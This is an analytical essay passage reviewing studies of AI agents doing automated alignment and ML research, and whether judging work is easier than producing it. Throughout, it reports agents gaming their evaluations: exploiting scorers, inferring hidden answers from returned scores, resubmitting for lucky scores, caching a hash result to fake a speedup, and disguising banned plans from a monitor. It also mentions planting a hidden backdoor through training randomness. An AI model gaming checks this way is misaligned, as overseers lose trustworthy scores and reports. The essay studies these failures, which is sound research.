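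Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5.

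The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, which kept each experiment under two hours. The researchers set up nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and all shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could send predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR, but they could not see the correct answers. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for studying a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The agents decided everything else, including which experiments to run.

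Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the example's floor and ceiling, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% at the agents'.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They were free to devise new methods, while the researchers tuned published ones. They also had 800 hours, several times what two people can work in a week. In addition, the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their test-set scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that this made the test set more like a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although even a much lower score would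 have been well above 0.23.

One method the agents devised, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong about different kinds of example and combines this with the strong model's own predictions to work out how likely each label is to be correct. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors. Statisticians have long used this kind of back-and-forth estimation. Another method keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples. The researchers thought most of the ideas were simple and intuitive, though they called this second method alien. Both methods look like new combinations of known techniques.

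The agents also did better when they chose their own way of working. During development, the researchers tried a fixed sequence of proposing an idea, planning, coding, testing and analysing. This produced worse results than prescribing no sequence, because agents left to themselves first ran experiments that took little compute and committed to full training only if these succeeded. The researchers hadn't confirmed this at full scale. But the agents did need the vague hints about where to start. Without those hints, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their best PGR was below 0.7, though that was still almost three times the human result.

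The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to checking mathematics and code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but its results on code were worse than the teacher's.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the unreliable-witness method, whose PGR was 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the 0.97 method would have transferred. Wen and colleagues suspected their way of drawing out the large model's own judgement was too crude,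 and they had tried only one. They also thought the agents' ideas tended to rely on features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

The agents found several ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and had the student ignore the teacher and choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had probably written each one and how often that model was right. Some retrained repeatedly and kept the luckiest result. Others inferred some of the hidden answers from changes in the returned score.

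None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding passed tests on harder questions from the same field, so a standard check for overfitting would have missed them. The researchers had used chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and they disqualified entries in which they found such tricks.

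Wen and colleagues had also chosen the problem because it has one objective measure of success, which Anthropic said most alignment problems lack. They concluded that designing evaluations that agents can't exploit was becoming the hard part of such research, in place of having and testing ideas.

### Ten alignment failures

In the August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put more effort into the evaluation. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

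For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five separate research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, so that it couldn't adjust its account to fit the result. An AI monitor read the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor to test the method.

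For each failure, the evaluator scored the method on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, so an agent couldn't do well if it neglected one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero.

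The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues then used tests that had played no part in the agents' scores:

- For every failure they had withheld one benchmark, stored where the agents couldn't read it. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. In some cases the withheld benchmark was a different portion of one the agents had optimised, which makes it an easier test.
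- They ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and judges the replies. The trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length.
- They applied the methods to larger models, and the gains held there too.

Written accounts give the size of those larger models as both 4.5 and 4.7 times the original, and both figures are correct because they refer to different tests. Chen and colleagues tested the deception method by moving from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion, which is 4.5 times the size. The largest of the ten increases was 4.7 times, for power seeking, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. Some of the others were much smaller, down to 1.8 times.

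The check for whether training had damaged other abilities was fairly weak. It rejected a method only if the model got clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, and it used so few questions that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer might well not accept a drop that large in exchange for a less sycophantic model.

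Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven failures. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Anthropic's summary of the study highlights the results for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the researchers closed 20%. This comparison overstates the difference. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, each of which tried roughly 150 methods. The 20% is the average of single submissions from six people, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human method. Chen and colleagues didn't treat the results as a direct contest, and suggested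 that people could choose the benchmarks, agents could find promising methods, and people could then refine them.

The agents' methods were also not very original. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals followed one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For deception, the best human and agent ideas were essentially the same: train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. An AI judge gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers made the agents discard proposals that the judge found too familiar, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

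Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference. This is surprising because vague hints helped a great deal in the April study. One possible reason is that the August agents all began with a literature survey, which already contained many directions to try.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned plan, and some cheated in more than one way. None of the flagged methods was reported as a winner. The monitor was the same model as the agents, though, and Chen and colleagues noted that the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

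Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This went much better than the production trial in April, but it tested less inventiveness because the agent could only choose training data. The 65% was also measured on the audit that the agent had been optimising for.

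### How original the solutions are

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set out mainly to measure originality, which neither Anthropic study did, and covered a wider range of engineering work. The researchers gave seven leading models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model, with 2 to 12 hours for each. Every task came with a working but deliberately poor solution, an expert's solution and an automatic scorer. Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers examined its best attempt, giving 252 solutions in all.

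Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these solutions into eight categories, using the changes to the code and the agent's own notes. The largest group, with 111 solutions, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Sixteen exploited the evaluation. The researchers reviewed every candidate for the "novel approach" category themselves and kept three. In one, an agent predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how objects were moving and then correcting the errors. The other two were an unusual design for a comparison circuit and the discovery that a few bits in one part of a neural network controlled much of its behaviour. All three used familiar parts, and the new step was recognising that they suited the task.

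Three is probably a conservative count, because the manual review could remove solutions that Claude had wrongly called novel but not add any that Claude had missed. Still, an unconventional solution with a high score was about five times as likely to be a loophole as a new idea, which matters to anyone relying on the score alone.

In another part of the study, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them in the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro reused a trick this way when it was asked to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short code. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster. The agent met most of the conditions for inventing a process, although not one that anyone wanted, because it found a repeatable method, wrote it down and reused it.

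The same study contains a better example. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the working instructions and control scripts of another agent, LongCat-2.0, after watching it on three tasks. Over four rounds it settled on three rules:

- find out what the scorer rewards
- try a larger change when progress stalls
- protect the best result so far

LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind. A different model, GPT-5.5, gained 0.03 from the same rules. There was no clear gain on unrelated work. The rules are a process in the office sense, a better way of organising a job, and they helped with tasks they hadn't been written for. The first rule is good advice for an engineer, but it would also help an agent find loopholes.

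In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about novelty. They ran agents based on GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B on ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They used Boden's terms in a narrower sense. A solution was P-creative if it differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, and H-creative if it differed from the solutions people had published there for that competition (between 877 and 3,747 per competition).

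To measure H-creativity, they found the published solutions most similar to the agent's and had GPT-5 rate the difference from 0 to 4. They measured usefulness separately:

impact = (agent's score − sample score) / (top human score − sample score)

If the sample entry scores 50, the best person 90 and the agent 80, the impact is 0.75.

The agents' solutions were more H-creative than those of human medalists but performed worse. Over the course of a run, each agent's attempts became more similar to one another while its scores improved. The researchers concluded that agents could reach unusual solutions but couldn't turn the novelty into better performance.

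The agents' lead in novelty may be less impressive than it looks. People submitted the medal-winning solutions after the competition had ended, when they could build on everything others had learnt, so it is unsurprising that these solutions resembled earlier work. An approach may also be missing from thousands of published solutions because it works badly. GPT-5's ratings of P-creativity agreed fairly well with human annotators' ratings (a correlation of 0.73), but that doesn't establish how well it judges novelty against a whole community's work.

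The two studies are compatible because they counted different things. Li and colleagues counted only high-scoring solutions whose central idea clearly went beyond established approaches, and found almost none. Bhushan and colleagues counted any difference from what people had published, whether or not it helped. An agent can easily meet the second standard without meeting the first.

### Research without a score

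The agents described so far could all check a number to see whether they were getting closer to their goal. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) describes Station, a system that gives agents no such number. Station is a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

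Du and Chung divided the results of each of three recent machine-learning papers into about ten smaller findings. They gave the agents each paper's main research question and the materials for experiments, but withheld the findings and turned off web access. An AI grader then counted how many of the findings the agents' reports contained with supporting evidence, and its grading closely matched a blinded expert check.

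Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates to others, recovered 15.4%, and versions of another system, AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. All of them had similar amounts of time for experiments. The models' training data may have included some of this research, particularly the 2025 conference paper on which Station did best, recovering 75.8% of the findings. But the other systems used some of the same models and recovered at most 19.2% of that paper's findings, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of Station's lead.

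Part of the lead came from rules that made agents persist. A supervising agent kept the others on their chosen direction for a fixed period. Agents also had to consider periodically whether a human researcher would find their work important. When Du and Chung removed both rules, recovery on the 2025 task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents could still find patterns inside the model they were studying, but they less often tested whether those patterns controlled its behaviour.

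Recovering a published finding is at best P-creative. To look for newer findings, Du and Chung ran two tasks that had no paper to match. One was on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference, such as a liking for cats, to a second "student" model through apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The agents found that the transfer weakened when the trainable part of the student was too large. Other researchers independently reported the same result after the agents' training cutoff. The agents then found that training only the student's early layers restored the transfer, a result Du and Chung believe is new.

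The agents were much less reliable at choosing questions. One of the 2025 paper's authors rated 24 research proposals that didn't overlap with its findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concerned minor details. Agents also tended to move towards work with measurable results. On the task with the lowest recovery, 41.9%, the original paper explained how a network represents and forgets information over time, but the agents often tried to improve the network's memory, which they could measure.

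### What kind of invention this is

Nearly all of these inventions are combination or exploration in Boden's sense. In Wiggins's framework, the systems found a better *T*, the method of searching the space, for results that people already recognised and valued. None of the studies clearly shows a system changing *R*, the rules of the space, as meta-analysis did. Most of them couldn't have shown this, because a scorer written beforehand can only reward results it was built to detect.

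The searches in AlphaEvolve, the work on machine-discovered learning rules and both Anthropic studies all needed a score to choose between proposals. Their results held up to different degrees when researchers measured something else. The learning rule worked in games outside the search, and the August methods passed benchmarks that the agents had never seen. The best April method kept about half its PGR on code, while another made no measurable difference to a production model. The first premise of the five-part argument, that AI systems can devise processes that are new and good, is therefore well supported where people can supply both a score and a separate test that the system can't see.

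Station depended less on a score, but people still supplied the questions, the experimental materials and the rule that agents must persist. People also judged afterwards which findings were valuable.

A team with twenty finished iron reviews could probably use such a loop now, searching for a better procedure on fifteen of them and keeping five for the final test. The team would need to be able to say what makes one review better than another to write the evaluator.

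## Whether judging work is easier than producing it

A system that writes mediocre iron reviews might still be able to recognise a good one. If so, it could write many, keep the best and improve without outside help. People would benefit too, because they could check work they couldn't have produced themselves.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most of the research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. People would evaluate the results with the help of other AI systems. The plan relied on a principle he called "evaluation is easier than generation". If it holds, a person helped by an AI system has an advantage over an equally capable system that produces the work, so people could keep supervising as the tasks got harder. Leike expected this to work for long enough to supervise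 a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

### Puzzles, proofs and peer review

Some tasks are quicker to check than to do. Wei gives Sudoku and crosswords as examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks for the primes back. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. These examples show an enormous difference only for tasks chosen because they are quick to check.

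Computer scientists have a more general version of the idea. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this large Sudoku grid have a solution?" is in NP, because a filled-in grid proves that the answer is yes, and a computer can check it quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, there are problems for which a computer can check an answer quickly but no method always finds one quickly.

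This claim is about problems in NP, where a quick check exists by definition. It gives no reason to think there is a quick way to check whether a review of the evidence on iron is good. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular judge, such as a language model, can carry out a check that is easy in theory.

Leike's everyday examples cover more of the work that people want to delegate. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it. His most detailed example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same acceptance decision on 77%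 of them.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. Still, the reviewers did better than chance with about 1% of the writers' effort, which supports the claim that judging can be informative even when it takes far less effort than writing.

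Leike himself gave exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. One is signatures, since it is easier to write your own than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine. Another is nutritional supplements. For example, a buyer without laboratory equipment can't tell whether an iron tablet contains the dose on the label, so poor products stay on sale.

He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else that the solution worked, so every developer would have to find it again. This argument shows why people need evaluation to be easier, but it doesn't show that evaluation is easier.

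### Wentworth's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that judging work is not, in general, easier than producing it. His simplest counterexample comes from computing. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

It isn't quite fair to compare writing one easy program that halts with judging whether any possible program halts. A person who asks for a program that halts can reject any that doesn't obviously do so and ask for a simpler one. This works unless a program looks fine but has a flaw that the person doesn't know to look for.

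Leike had also conceded that work designed to deceive can be hard to judge. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this would read the training code and find nothing wrong.

In ordinary life, Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that most goods in his house are probably worse than they need to be in ways he never noticed. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have little reason to fix the faults. He thinks AI systems would do alignment research badly for the same reason, because the people delegating it don't fully understand what they want or what to look out for. Paul Christiano, the researcher he is answering, is much more hopeful about delegation. Wentworth and his readers went on to discuss whether most real problems are in NP at all,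 and he gave four examples of problems that he thinks aren't:

- He wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He can't write down a test for that, and he couldn't check a supposed proof of it either, because he doesn't know his values well enough to spot a wrong assumption about them.
- A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. It fails. The worker who made one connector can't tell whether that part was to blame without a large and costly investigation.
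- A biology paper claims that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics or clumsy fraud, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right.
- A contractor delivers part of an app as a large piece of code. Stating precisely what the code should do, so that a program can verify it, may take as much work as writing it.

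In the fridge example, unlike the other three, the buyer is missing what Wiggins calls *E*, the standard of value. One reader replied that nobody has turned "choose the best fridge" into a computational problem at all, so it can't be a hard one. A more capable judge wouldn't help until somebody settled what "best" meant. For the connector and the biology paper, the standard is clear but the evidence is missing. All the evidence is available for the code, but examining it takes a lot of work.

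The examples show that many valuable tasks have no check that is both easy and complete, but not that delegating such tasks is a mistake. A buyer with an hour to spend needs a fridge that is better than one they could build, not the best fridge possible. Wentworth's claim about household goods is also a prediction about what close research would find. He thinks it is testable, but says testing it would take a lot of work because it would mean researching many products. Another reader reported the opposite experience, saying that when he studied popular products more closely, he usually found clever ideas he had missed.

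Another reply is that people can split checking into finding flaws and confirming them. A security hole in a large program is hard to find, but once someone points it out, others can usually confirm it. Leike cited an experiment in which an AI model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. But if the critic reports no flaws, the work may be sound or the critic may have missed something.

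### A formal definition

To measure any of this, researchers need a definition. The generation-verification gap is, loosely, the difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this precise by asking how much better a model's answers become when a judge filters them. In simplified notation:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

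Here *f* is the model that produces the answers, *g* is the judge, and *J* is the average true quality. When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains by judging its own answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are correct. The judge keeps 50 of them, of which 30 are correct. Filtering raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

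For a single question, the definition can be rewritten as:

gap = covariance of verdict and quality / average verdict

The verdict is 1 if the judge keeps an answer and 0 if it discards it, and quality is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the average product of the two is 0.30 and the product of their averages is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the covariance is 0.10. Dividing this by the average verdict, 0.5, gives a gap of 0.20, as before. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the verdicts are positively correlated with quality, even slightly. It is zero if the verdicts are unrelated to quality or if all the answers are equally good.

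A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example, the gain is 20 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is one third.

### What a judge buys

The same reasoning shows how much a judge is worth to someone who wants a single good answer. Suppose a system drafts 16 iron reviews and a judge picks its favourite. Assume that true quality and the judge's score are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and their relationship is a straight line plus noise, with correlation *r*. On average, the highest of 16 scores is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction *r* of that lead reflects quality, and the rest is luck, so:

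expected gain in quality = *r* × 1.77 standard deviations

If *r* = 0.5, the favourite is on average 0.88 standard deviations better than a typical draft. If experts' scores for the drafts averaged 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the judge's favourite would score about 69 on average, and a perfect judge's favourite about 78. If *r* = 0, the favourite is on average no better than a draft chosen at random.

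The table gives the expected gain, in standard deviations, for different numbers of drafts.

| Drafts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Generating more drafts does little to make up for a weak judge. A judge whose *r* is 0.5 does slightly worse choosing from 1,000 drafts than a perfect judge does choosing from 16. The figures for large numbers of drafts are also optimistic, because a real judge's mistakes tend to be concentrated among the drafts it scores highest, especially if developers have trained the system to score well with that judge.

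Picking the best of several drafts also can't add what none of them contains. Suppose only one in a thousand drafts of a review includes the trials found by searching for "ferritin". The chance that at least one of 16 drafts includes them is 1.6%. The rest of the time, even a perfect judge can only pick the best of 16 reviews that all lack those trials.

Loops such as AlphaEvolve partly get around this, because their later rounds can contain programs that the first round was very unlikely to produce. But the loop will discard an unusual improvement if the judge can't recognise it when it first appears.

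### Measurements on mathematics, trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models that are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and judge each answer once. They tried several ways of judging, including a score out of ten with reasons and a knockout tournament between answers.

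On mathematics problems, the smallest models got some answers right but gained nothing from nearly all the ways of judging. Larger models usually gained a little. For one 72-billion-parameter model, three ways of judging each added between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three added 3.65. With a suitable way of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

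On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model. The researchers had expected this, since a model that hasn't learnt a fact has little to check an answer against.

The Sudoku results were more surprising. A person can check a 4×4 puzzle at a glance, but only the largest models gained anything from judging their own attempts. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles at first, and judging its attempts added 17 points, roughly tripling its accuracy. A model from the same family with 7 billion parameters gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggested that models had seen many worked checks of mathematics in their training text but few of Sudoku, which may be why the smaller ones couldn't carry out such an easy check.

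They also paired different models as producer and judge. The gap grew as the judge became stronger. It shrank as the producer became stronger, because a better producer's mistakes are harder to spot. A judge that is good enough for this year's system may therefore add much less to next year's.

When models trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A single answer became more likely to be correct, but a set of many answers became less likely to include a correct one, which suggests that the models had stopped producing some of their rarer correct answers. This is another case of the selection problem, but here the judge helped remove good candidates from later rounds.

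### Facts

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap that other researchers had often treated as one. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A computational gap arises in problems such as Sudoku, where solving takes more work than checking. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good writing and being able to write it.

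They studied the factual kind by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight open models from four families on sentences stating each fact in ten ways. During training, they asked each model both to supply the answer ("What is the cure?") and to judge a proposed one ("Is this the cure?").

The models learnt to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and stayed well above recall.

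The researchers then replaced the original answers with new ones. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and the old when asked to judge. This could be a serious fault in a judge. For example, a model that had learnt a revised dose of iron might recommend the new dose in its own review but also approve someone else's review that recommended the old one.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models by asking about real events. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two friends disagree about a score and one is right, a model asked about each claim separately will accept only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise,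 it will accept both or neither.

These results seem to contradict the tiny trivia gap in *Mind the Gap*, but the tests were different. Davidson and colleagues compared how often models recalled answers correctly with how often they judged them correctly, and guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. The wrong answers in their test also came from outside the model, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which were already probable enough for the model to produce.

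If GPT-5.4 judged its own basketball answers as well as it judged other people's, filtering out the answers it judged wrong would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The trivia result is a reason to expect a much smaller gain, though it comes from older models. When asked to reason for longer, GPT-5.4 accepted more correct statements but also more incorrect ones, so it wasn't a better judge overall.

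### Stories

The aesthetic gap is harder to measure because a short story has no correct answer to check it against. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and select the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the selected story with one the same small model had written in a single attempt.

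More than half the time, GPT-5.2 preferred the story the small model had selected, even when the small model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. This shows only that the small models' preferences agree with GPT-5.2's to some extent, since they could all favor the same kind of bad writing.

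In their next experiment, the researchers trained the model with 4 billion parameters to write stories that an unchanged copy of itself preferred. The copy compared stories in pairs, using one criterion at first, with another criterion added every 100 training steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

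The trained model still lost most comparisons with a model of 14 billion parameters, although its win rate rose from 2% to 28%. The training also relied on criteria that people had written. When the researchers gave the model all the criteria at once and rewarded it for an absolute score, it soon stopped improving, partly because it had learnt to exploit the judge.

Having the judge compare responses instead of scoring each one separately helped more with stories than with medical advice. When Motwani and colleagues kept the gradually growing list of criteria but used absolute scores, the trained model's win rate on one story benchmark was 56%, compared with 74% for the full method. On a set of health questions, the improvement was 13.4% with scores and 14.6% with comparisons. Their explanation is that a judge can score a single response fairly consistently on "lists all side effects", but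 finds "has a clear plot" easier to judge when it has two stories to compare.

These studies support a limited version of the second premise of the five-part argument, that AI systems can tell good work from bad. Models often judge better than chance, and sometimes well enough to improve their own work. But how far people can rely on a model's verdict also depends on what kind of check is available, which varies widely between fields.

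### Formal proof

Mathematics has the most reliable way to check work. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

But most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose, which takes an expert to check. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

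OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced by the start of August, presented results on ten long-standing open problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a public repository contained Lean versions of the work, and that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

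With a proof checker, those missing failures affect the cost of the published results but not their truth. They would matter much more with an unreliable judge. If the judge wrongly approved 5% of bad arguments, a company could submit 200 bad arguments and publish the ten or so that passed.

But checking the proofs couldn't show whether the results were as new as OpenAI had claimed. According to Scientific American, experts who studied the nearly 250-page paper said that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had originally claimed that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but finding out whether the idea is H-creative requires a search of the literature. A mathematician also has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the prose and decide whether the result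 is important.

Suppose a company released 500 manuscripts by an AI system at once, half with proofs that Lean had checked and half with proofs in ordinary prose. A mathematician who wanted to build on a Lean-checked result would need to read the formal statement carefully but wouldn't need to check the individual steps. For the other 250, somebody would have to follow the whole argument. At a week per manuscript, that would take one specialist almost five years without a holiday. If work became this easy to produce, checking it could be the bottleneck even if checking were far easier than producing the work had been for a human mathematician.

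### Code, experiments and arguments

**Running code.** Wei points out that a person can spend minutes trying a website that took a team years to build. But running a program only shows what it does with the inputs that someone tries. Finding a security hole this way may take a long time, and Wentworth's buyer may never find it. Leike adds that if people suspect an AI system has hidden something harmful in its code, they can't safely run it to find out. Reading the code closely enough to rule this out could take longer than writing a new version.

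Judging work loses much of its advantage over producing it when the judge has to run a slow experiment. In Wentworth's biology paper, for example, being sure of the result may require repeating the experiment, which can take as much time and money as the original did. A quick test would make it possible to choose among 16 review procedures in an afternoon. But if the only trustworthy test of a procedure is whether people who follow its advice feel less tired after three months, choosing among 16 means running 16 trials. The weak-to-strong study avoided this problem by using models so small that each experiment took under two hours.

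There may be no experiment that can test a conceptual claim such as "this is the right definition of a good review". Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether any given piece of conceptual work was real progress. The claim that questions usually have answers that are easy to verify is itself an example, and one of Wentworth's readers found it funny that so many smart people disagreed about it.

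By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than ever, but his optimism depended less on his general principle. In *Alignment is not solved*, he listed areas of alignment where researchers had found ways to measure progress, including weak-to-strong training with its PGR score. He also reported that his team had made little progress on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", despite working on this for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had correct labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning couldn't help much.

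Leike suggested ways to manage without good judgement on such tasks. AI researchers could try many ideas, including ones a person with better taste would reject, and people could then filter the findings. The AI researchers could also replicate the most interesting results many times, which is a good way to catch lucky ones. One reader objected that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so there may be no independent researcher to catch an error in judgement. If every copy of a model confuses iron levels in the blood with feeling less tired, a hundred replications will support the same wrong conclusion.

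## When the judge is the system that did the work

How likely a judge is to repeat the author's mistakes depends on what the two share. People say "the model checks its own output" to describe at least three arrangements.

| Who checks the iron review | What the judge shares with the author | A mistake that could survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model, later in the same answer | Everything it learnt in training, the instructions and all its reasoning so far | It misread a dose early on, and the check starts from the misread figure |
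| A fresh copy that sees only the question and the finished review | Everything it learnt in training | It learnt to treat higher iron levels in the blood as proof that people feel less tired |
| A different model | Often much of the training text | Many published reviews make the same mistake, and both models learnt it from them |

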